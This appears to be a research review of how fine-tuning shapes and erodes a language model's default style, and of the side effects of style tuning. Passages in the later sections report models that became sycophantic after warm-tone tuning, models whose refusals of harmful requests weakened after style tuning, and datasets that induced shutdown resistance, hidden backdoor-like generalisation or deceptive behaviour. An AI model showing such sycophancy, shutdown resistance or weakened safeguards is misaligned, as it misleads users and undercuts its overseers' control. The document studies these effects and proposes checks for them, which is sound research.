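A pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, called resistance, should make tuning the model harder than undoing the tuning. To test this, Ji and colleagues divided a tuning set into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and vice versa.

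Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The losses were closest at 0.1719 against 0.1721 and furthest apart at 0.2268 against 0.3229. But the two directions used different target texts. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss even without any pull toward the pretrained state.

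Rebound is a tuned model's return toward its earlier behaviour when it is trained further. Ji and colleagues tested for it by tuning Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive IMDb film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. To test a model, they gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review, let it write the rest, and used a classifier to measure the share of completions that were positive. The prompts didn't ask for a particular sentiment, so this comes close to measuring a default, although sentiment has more to do with content than style.

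The models tuned on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up below those of models tuned on fewer. Scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained state.

The pattern also appeared when training started with negative reviews, and when the second stage used DPO. The early fall was faster in larger Qwen models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in later TinyLlama checkpoints (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion training tokens).

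The fall alone is weak evidence of elasticity, because training on negative reviews would teach almost any model to write negative reviews. The effects of model size and pretraining volume are better evidence, but later checkpoints from the same training run are also more capable, which could change how quickly they learn from new reviews.

If style behaves the same way, an inclusive norm taught with more than 20,000 examples could start to weaken after a few hundred ordinary Polish answers. Adding more examples of the same kind might not help much, since the most heavily tuned models declined fastest.

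### How fast compliance can change

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) follow training one step at a time, so they don't have to assume that the model learns from all its data at once. They define an alignment score as the probability that the model's answer to a randomly chosen request is acceptable, which can be judged by safety, helpfulness or style. For a norm against headings, the score would be the share of answers without headings.

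A small training step changes the compliance score in proportion to the probability of compliance times the probability of non-compliance. The step therefore has little effect when nearly all answers already comply, because little probability remains to shift from non-compliant answers, and when almost none comply, because there is little compliance for training to build on.

A small change in the logits moves compliance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the compliance rate. This product is 0.25 when compliance is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same change moves compliance about 25 times as much in the middle as near either end. For example, multiplying the odds of complying by 1.1 raises compliance from 50% to 52.4%, but only from 99% to 99.1%.

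A compliance percentage can make a default look more secure than it is. If later training steadily lowers the log-odds of compliance, the percentage will hardly move while it is near 99%, then drop quickly as it approaches 50%. Someone who checks only the percentage may notice the problem late.

### The driving force and the rebound force

Huang and colleagues' formula multiplies the product by the sum of two forces. The driving force comes from the training text, and it favours compliance if the text is more like the model's compliant answers than its non-compliant ones.

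The rebound comes from the part of the training gradient that lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have written. A model with a strong default mostly predicts that default, so this part of the gradient mainly lowers the default's probability.

The simplest case has one compliant token, one non-compliant token and no influence between positions. The driving force is then +1 for a compliant example and −1 for a non-compliant one. If $p$ is the probability of complying, the rebound force is $1-2p$:

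| Current compliance | Rebound force | Total, compliant example | Total, non-compliant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.98 | +1.98 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 99% | −0.98 | +0.02 | −1.98 |

When a model follows the house style 99% of the time, a training example that breaks the style produces a gradient 99 times as large as one that follows it, and in the opposite direction. This comes from the earlier calculation for a single choice point. If 99% of later examples follow the style, the gradients cancel out and the default doesn't change. The obvious precaution is to convert later training data to the house style as well.

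In this simple case, the rebound force pulls toward 50% rather than toward the pretraining habit. A model that uses headings 99% of the time is as easy to move as one that avoids them 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues' experiments support this symmetry, since models tuned toward bad behaviour also returned to normal after a few steps of harmless training. Unlike the elasticity theory, the formula doesn't include dataset size.

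### Why less varied data strengthens the rebound

The rebound force also depends on how similar the compliant answers are. In the simplest version of the formula, the force on a compliant model is weighted by the sum of the squared probabilities of its compliant tokens. If every plain answer starts with "Mostly", the sum is 1. If ten plain openings are equally likely, it is $10\times0.1^2$, or 0.1. Lowering one token's probability reduces compliance more when every plain answer starts with that token than when only one in ten does.

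Huang and colleagues tested whether more varied training data makes a behaviour last longer, using refusals of harmful requests. They built four training sets, ranging from a single fixed sentence to refusals rewritten in ten styles, including playful, poetic and technical. Models trained on the less varied sets lost the behaviour faster, even when the later training used a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. Training on unrelated data is a better test of durability than training on the opposite behaviour.

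The result creates some tension for house style, because a style norm makes answers more alike, and consistent training answers make the norm more reliable, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The best compromise is probably to be strict about the features the norm covers and vary everything else. For example, training answers can all avoid headings but still differ in openings, length, subject and tone.

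### Why a trained behaviour returns faster

Huang and colleagues also predict a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a behaviour returns faster if the model has learned it before. Reversing the training can bring the behaviour's score back to its original level without undoing every change in the model. For example, the model might again write plain answers only 1% of the time, but those answers could still resemble the plain examples from the first round. New plain examples would then fit them better, so the driving force towards plain writing would be stronger.

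They tested the prediction on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B that had been lightly tuned to follow instructions. They trained the models on 8,192 positive film reviews, then on negative ones, then on positive ones again, and also ran the experiment with the sentiments swapped. As in Ji and colleagues' work, the models were tested by completing a review from its first few tokens.

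In the second stage, the scores quickly returned to their original level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. The third stage started from checkpoints whose scores were within half a percentage point of the original. In both directions, models with a longer first stage regained the first sentiment faster.

The researchers also checked whether the first stage still affected Gemma's predictions at those checkpoints. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the first-stage positive reviews was −3.000 for the original model. It was −2.893 after a first stage of 128 steps and −2.874 after one of 1,024 steps, so each token was typically about 11% and 13% more probable, respectively, than under the original model.

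Much of this trace may come from exposure to film reviews in general rather than from their sentiment. By then the models had trained on both positive and negative reviews, which would make any film review more predictable, while the original model had trained on neither. The difference between 128 and 1,024 steps is a fairer measure, and it is only about 2%. The faster return in the third stage is stronger evidence.

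Other research suggests that a model can stop showing a behaviour before it loses what produced it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), models learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data that left out some of its rules. They soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules eroded much more slowly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits, extracted early in pretraining, could still steer a model after all of its later tuning.

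If a company trains a model to write plain prose by default and the model starts to lose that habit, restoring it may take fewer examples than teaching it did. But the model has had much more training in using headings, so they should return easily too.

### Later training on other tasks

The most direct evidence about a style default comes from PLLuM's Polish emails, where preference tuning brought back some of the English punctuation that earlier tuning had removed. *SAME* (2026) describes a similar loss in a model that answers questions about images. The model first learned to answer science questions, and its science score fell as it trained on other tasks with different formatting. The score partly recovered after the model trained on a task whose labels often started with a capital letter, such as "Golden retriever". Learning to name dog breeds is unlikely to have improved the model's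 knowledge of science, so part of the earlier drop probably came from losing a capitalization habit.

Skills from instruction tuning can fade in the same way. *Forget About It* (2025) found that after 2,000 training steps on other tasks, a model's loss on an earlier task was of the same order of magnitude as the loss of a model never trained on that task. This result is about a skill the model uses on request, rather than a default style. Losses of the same order of magnitude can also differ considerably, so the model may have kept much of the skill.

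The amount of damage depends on the new examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tuned assistant models on 3,000 examples chosen from a set of 15,000 harmless ones. They compared examples that produced large gradients with examples that produced middling ones, and measured how far each model's predictions ended up from those of the pretrained model and the original assistant:

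| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on the examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions. Bach and colleagues describe these examples as format mismatches, where the training answer was very short, such as a category label, but the assistant would have written at length. A difference in style may therefore be a major cause of drift, even when the new data are good. If so, rewriting new training answers in the assistant's default style would protect that style by keeping the gradients small and providing more examples of it.

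Another option is to keep the new task in a separate context. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to take a knowledge test in one of two layouts, labelled "Question/Answer" or "Problem/Result", and then trained on school mathematics in the same layout or the other one. Training in the layout a model had already learned generally did more harm to its ability to follow instructions. This is compatible with Bach and colleagues' results. New answers do the most damage when they contradict the model's habits in a familiar context, and a different layout makes the context less familiar.

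*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that models forget much less during ordinary fine-tuning when developers choose the training settings to preserve old abilities as well as to teach new ones. Experiments with settings chosen only for the new task may therefore exaggerate how easily a default is lost.

There is less evidence about later reinforcement learning, and it is mixed. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers performed more consistently across the personas assigned in prompts, but could be less faithful to those personas, and so less able to adopt a style on request. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow a set of rules that included favouring American companies and certain cheeses. Reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking other rules often weakened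 the pro-American preference, though some of the trained behaviour survived.

None of these experiments gave a model a house style, trained it on something unrelated, and then measured its style on neutral requests. A researcher could do this fairly cheaply by training a model tuned to avoid headings on programming problems and counting the headings in its answers to everyday questions at regular intervals during training.

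### Asking a trained character to stop

Users can also try to override a default. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) took three small models already tuned as assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and gave each 11 different characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a nonchalant one.

Each character started as a list of about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered requests with the list in its system prompt, while the small model answered them without it. The small model was then trained with DPO, a form of preference tuning, to prefer the larger model's answers over its own. In a second stage, it was trained on 10,000 reflections it had written on its own character and 2,000 conversations it had generated with a copy of itself.

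To test the characters, the researchers added one of eight instructions, such as not to role-play or to use a neutral tone, to each of 500 requests. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer. The researchers compared the trained models with models given a character through a system prompt or through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it writes.

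The trained models kept their characters best on average. System prompts were the least reliable, and the added instruction often produced the usual helpful-assistant style. Steering preserved the characters well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and it tended to produce exaggerated or incoherent text. A judge model rated the trained models' answers as more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, although the same model had written the preferred answers for the first stage of training.

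The classifier had to choose one of the 11 characters and had no "ordinary assistant" option, so it could identify a character from faint traces in an answer that most readers would consider neutral.

A high score isn't always desirable, either. Some of the eight instructions asked the model to respond in the way that felt most natural to it, and a model with a new default should then stay in character. Others explicitly asked for a neutral style, and a model that stays sarcastic after such a request has a rigid habit rather than a default that users can override. The published scores average the two kinds of instruction, so they can't show whether training produced a rigid habit or an overridable default.

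Another test avoids this problem. The original, untrained model answered a request, and the trained model then had to continue the conversation after the user wrote "Tell me more." Nobody asked it to drop its character, but the conversation already contained an answer in the old style. These are the classifier's $F_1$ scores for the second answer:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
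|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After both stages, the models mostly kept their characters even when one answer in the conversation was in the old style. The self-written conversations may have helped by giving the models practice at keeping a character for ten turns. Maiya and colleagues tested how well the characters withstand prompts, but they didn't test for rebound, because they didn't train the models on anything else afterwards.

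### Long conversations

Styles that come from a prompt usually weaken as a conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes one proposed explanation, that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows.

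*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked prompted styles over 100 turns. Sarcastic versions of DeepSeek and GPT became much milder, with their ratings for inappropriate communication falling by 2.9 and 3.0 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was steadier. All three models became warmer when they were supposed to be cold. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), prompted characters also lost knowledge, style and consistency over time, and their personality scores moved toward those of the same model without a character. The decline was greater in conversations with a task to complete.

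A prompted style can also disappear all at once. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a fault that makes several agent programs drop the system prompt when a user resumes a session. The earlier messages still show the persona, but the model may revert to the default assistant.

Tuning reduces this kind of drift but doesn't eliminate it. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic debates and measured how well a classifier could match speeches to speakers. The average drift was 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for tuned ones, but tuning reduced drift in only 12 of 18 comparisons. Tuned speakers often became easier to recognize as a debate went on, because the training examples included earlier dialogue and so resembled later turns more than opening ones. A company that wants its style to last through long conversations should therefore include long conversations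 in its training data.

An assistant's trained default can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal states across 100 conversations on each kind of topic, with up to 15 turns per conversation and no system prompt. The models stayed close to their usual assistant state when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI.

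*ContextEcho* (2026), a study of 23 models from ten organizations, did find drift in coding. The drift mainly affected register and how the models described themselves. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the older part of a session with a summary, which many programs do to save space, didn't reliably restore the original register. The two studies measured different things, and fifteen turns may also be too few to reveal drift in coding, since some *ContextEcho* sessions ran to 1,500 steps.

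## What else changes along with the style?

Tuning a model's style can also change how often the model is right, which harmful requests it refuses and what opinions it expresses. The size of these changes depends on the style. In the best-controlled experiment, teaching five models a warm tone raised their error rates by about 7 percentage points, while teaching three of them a cold tone left their accuracy about the same or improved it.

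Instruction tuning can change what a model says as well as its style, partly because the loss rewards the model for reproducing both the content and the style of the training answers. Some styles also appear with particular beliefs or attitudes in the pretraining text, so a model that learns one of these styles may pick up the beliefs or attitudes too.

### Sounding like a better-informed model

In 2023 many developers tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how well this worked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT answers that people had shared online and tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of them.

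About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better. The style had certainly carried over. The last column of this table compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second answer to the same request:

| Style measure | LLaMA before tuning | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
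|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

These figures come close to measuring a default, though some requests probably asked for a list.

Knowledge did not improve along with style. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a tidy list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, so using a model as the judge didn't solve the problem.

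The lower factual scores may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The test accepts only exact matches with the expected answer, so a model that has learned to give long answers can lose points even when it is correct. Gudibande and colleagues raised the larger model's score to 27 by tuning it on 6,000 short factual answers instead, and format may account for some of that gain too.

Imitating training answers could produce confident errors. When an answer contains a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, training still rewards the model for stating it. One pass through the data won't teach the model thousands of new facts, but it can teach the model to write as if it had learned them. A company that wants to change only the style should therefore prefer answers whose facts the model learned in pretraining.

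### Filling out an answer with false details

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such errors in the training data. They tuned base models, mainly from the Llama-2 family, on datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

In a token-by-token comparison of the tuned and base models, using Lin and colleagues' method, LoRA changed the predictions mostly in the first 5% of each sentence. The tokens that shifted were mainly those that begin an answer and stylistic words such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning shifted all kinds of tokens throughout the sentence.

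The fully tuned models were also less accurate. When GPT-4 graded answers to 800 requests, a model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy and usefulness than one fully tuned on 326 times as many.

Four experts marked false or irrelevant phrases in the models' answers and searched the training data for their source. They linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully tuned models to training examples, usually about a similar subject, but only 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. One fully tuned model, asked for the longest and shortest English words, borrowed from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The percentages don't measure how often each model was wrong, and they depend on the experts' judgment of what counts as a link.

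The length of the training answers also caused errors. A Llama model fully fine-tuned on LIMA's long answers often began its answers correctly, then extended them with made-up details. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, the resulting model made up less and scored higher for accuracy and helpfulness, though its answers had less depth. Favoring short answers may therefore make factual answers more reliable, even if it hurts performance in mathematics.

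### Does LoRA protect what a model knows?

LoRA also did better in other early experiments. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models tuned on programming instructions scored 0.509 on tests of their earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were much closer, at 0.567 with LoRA and 0.559 with full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA tended to forget less even when both methods learned the new task equally well, but that some training settings made it forget more.

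Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, attribute much of this advantage to the choice of learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* had compared the methods at the rate where each learned the new task best. Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For any LoRA model, they could find a fully tuned one that forgot less and learned the new task at least as well, as long as they used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining.

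This weakens one of Ghosh and colleagues' conclusions from 2024. They used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so their LoRA models may have kept more knowledge partly because the training changed them less. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have done as well.

None of these comparisons was designed to measure how much a model forgets while learning a particular house style. LoRA doesn't rule out side effects, since the experiment on warm tone used it for four of its five models.

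### A warmer tone and more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change the tone of a model's answers without changing their content. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic, informal and validating while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten answers.

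The test questions didn't ask for warmth, so the experiment measures what happens when warmth becomes the default. Averaged over the models, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall rise was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average rise on any of the four tests.)

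The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when the user was deferential. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as London being the capital of France.

To check whether any tuning would have done this, Ibrahim and colleagues tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the model and the type of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. The warm models' answers were somewhat shorter than the originals', but controlling for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.

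The researchers suspect that warmth and agreement go together in human writing because people soften hard truths to protect a relationship. A model that learns the warm phrasing may learn the softening with it. GPT-4o may also have toned down some corrections when it rewrote the training answers to be warmer, which would have taught the model some of the agreement directly. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten answers by hand. If the rewriting did contribute, doing it more carefully might reduce the problem, for instance by including answers that disagree kindly but clearly.

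Standard tests would not have shown most of this. The warm models did about as well as the original models on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

### Refusals in the trained style

Some style tuning weakens refusals. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 harmless examples. Some sets contained only requests for lists, and others only requests for poems. They tested the tuned models on 2,134 harmful requests phrased in several styles.

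The models complied with more harmful requests after training, especially those in the style they had trained on. Training on list-style requests weakened refusals the most overall, including for requests in other styles, while training on varied styles weakened them the least. Replacing half of the styled requests with plain ones reduced the effect. The researchers think that a model trained on many harmless requests in one style learns to treat that style as a sign that a request is harmless.

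Their remedy is to add a few examples of refusals to the training data, with the harmful requests phrased in the trained style. Fifty of these were enough for 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how tuning changed the share of harmful requests in the trained style that Llama complied with, in percentage points:

| Trained style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the trained style |
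|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |

For lists, the mixed examples worked nearly as well. For the other styles, only the matched examples kept compliance at or below its original level. List training raised the model's win rate on harmless list requests slightly less with the matched examples (7.0 points) than without any (8.6 points).

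The training and test requests in this experiment named the style, so it measured style on request. When developers tune a default style with requests that don't mention style, the model has no such phrase to associate with harmless requests, so the danger may be smaller. That could help explain why warm tuning left refusals intact. Another likely reason is that Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in their training data, whereas Xiao and colleagues filtered out answers with safety-related content. A company that converts its training data to a house style should convert the refusals too.

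### Wording that implies a kind of writer

Training a model on a narrow change of wording can alter its answers on unrelated subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century.

A simple calculation shows why pretraining makes this possible. A base model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing, and vocabulary is good evidence. Suppose a 19th-century writer is $r$ times as likely as a modern one to use each outdated name. After $n$ independent names, the odds are

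$$\frac{P(\text{19th century}\mid\text{names})}{P(\text{modern}\mid\text{names})}=r^{n}\,\frac{P(\text{19th century})}{P(\text{modern})}$$

If the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and $r$ is 20, four names are enough to raise them to 16 to 1 in favour of the 19th century. Tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but it can have a similar result. Making the model write like a 19th-century author on every subject raises the probability of all the old names in the training data at once. The narrower rule, "use old names for birds", fits the data equally well, but the data favours it only if some examples show modern answers on other subjects.

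Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this with training data that differed mostly in tone. They wrote accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the facts but adding talk of "clean" and "pure" food. They tuned GPT-4.1 on each version and presented the models with dangerous false beliefs, such as a user's claim that a 5G tower was causing intrusive thoughts. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how firmly it challenged the belief. The original model scored 0.74 and the one tuned on the wellness version scored 0.58. A model trained on false answers scored 0.10.

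The wellness model also scored as more credulous on subjects like history, architecture and hiring. Some of this increase probably comes from the judging, because the score also rose by 0.27 on neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. The judge may have been reacting to the model's tone rather than any belief. The drop in pushback is harder to explain this way, though a sympathetic tone could also make a correction look weaker to a judge.

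Other datasets in the study differed in content as well as style. Training on 200 economics answers with a right-wing or left-wing slant, all in dry academic prose, moved the model's views in the same direction on subjects like criminal justice and the environment. Training on fifty workplace answers in the style of a human resources consultant moved the model's views left almost as far as the left-wing economics answers did. The shift on other subjects was smaller when Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual voice and kept the content. Perhaps training on a familiar voice is less likely to make the model write as a different kind of person.

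The same could happen with a norm of inclusive wording. In the pretraining text, people who write inclusive Polish may tend to hold particular political views, so a model tuned to write it might shift toward those views on unrelated subjects. Nobody has tested the Polish models for this. Their training data covers a wide range of texts, including laws and parliamentary debates, which may make such a shift less likely.

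Adding ordinary data reduces the spread of opinions to other subjects but doesn't reliably stop it. When half the training examples were general assistant answers, the left-wing economics model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten other subject areas, while the right-wing model differed in only two. Inoculation prompting might also help, but it could also suppress the wanted style.

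### How common and predictable are these effects?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) produced many more examples like the bird names. Each of their 6,575 small datasets made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona, resistance to being shut down and signs of distress. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training data. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

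These datasets came from a deliberate search, so the number doesn't show how often ordinary training data has such effects. The effects aren't confined to one model, though. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets produced their effect in all five of the other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. For the 19th-century persona, the figure was 85%.

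However, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. They report that the bird-name researchers had the same problem. A developer who sees no side effect after one training run therefore can't assume that the next run will have none.

Reading the data isn't a reliable way to predict a side effect either. Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine learning researchers examples from the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so random guesses would have been right half the time. The participants were right 63% of the time and a GPT-5.6 model 86%. Much of the model's success came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour Ye and colleagues had aimed for counted as correct, the participants scored 21%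 and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guesses.

### Checks before and after tuning

A test that takes little compute can sometimes predict, before any training, how tuning will change a model's opinions. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original model's prompt and asked it about unrelated subjects. When the examples shifted its opinions, tuning usually shifted them further in the same direction. But tuning sometimes caused a large shift where the prompt had caused none, so the test can't rule out a problem.

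The other checks compare the model's answers before and after tuning:

- **Accuracy:** The questions should include some where the user is upset or states a false belief, because standard tests missed the errors of the warm models. Scoring should accept a correct answer in any format. Tasks outside the training data matter too, since one Polish model became worse at translation and DPO against stock phrases lowered the quality of stories.
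- **Refusals:** The same harmful requests should appear in plain wording, in the trained style and in a few others. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether added safety examples have made the model refuse too much.
- **Other styles:** The model should still write a bulleted list, a formal letter or a joke when someone asks for one.
- **Unrelated opinions:** Politics, health and the model's view of itself are obvious subjects to cover. Multiple-choice questions avoid the risk that a judge reacts to the new tone, and neutral questions show whether the scores move for no good reason.

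Each check needs enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance. If errors rise from 10% to 17%, the difference is about 3.3 times its standard error with 500 questions per model. With 100 questions per model, it is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Running the checks at several points during training also helps. The models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment gained most of their warmth in the first two passes through the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code mastered the coding task before they became hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions. Training GPT-4o with a learning rate multiplier of 0.03 removed 76.5% of the unwanted behaviour and kept 97.7% of the task performance. If house style works the same way, this is another reason to stop training once the style levels off.

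Results on the trained task may also help predict results on other subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that after models were trained on medical questions, their rate of unsafe answers to those questions tracked their rate on questions about home repairs, and a single relationship held across models. A developer could use such a relationship to estimate a side effect, but would first have to think of the other subject and test a few models on it.

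If a check finds a change, training a second model on the same requests and facts in the old style can help show how much of the change comes from tuning in general and how much from the new style. The cold-style models in the warmth experiment served much the same purpose. Without them, the extra errors could have been mistaken for ordinary damage from fine-tuning.
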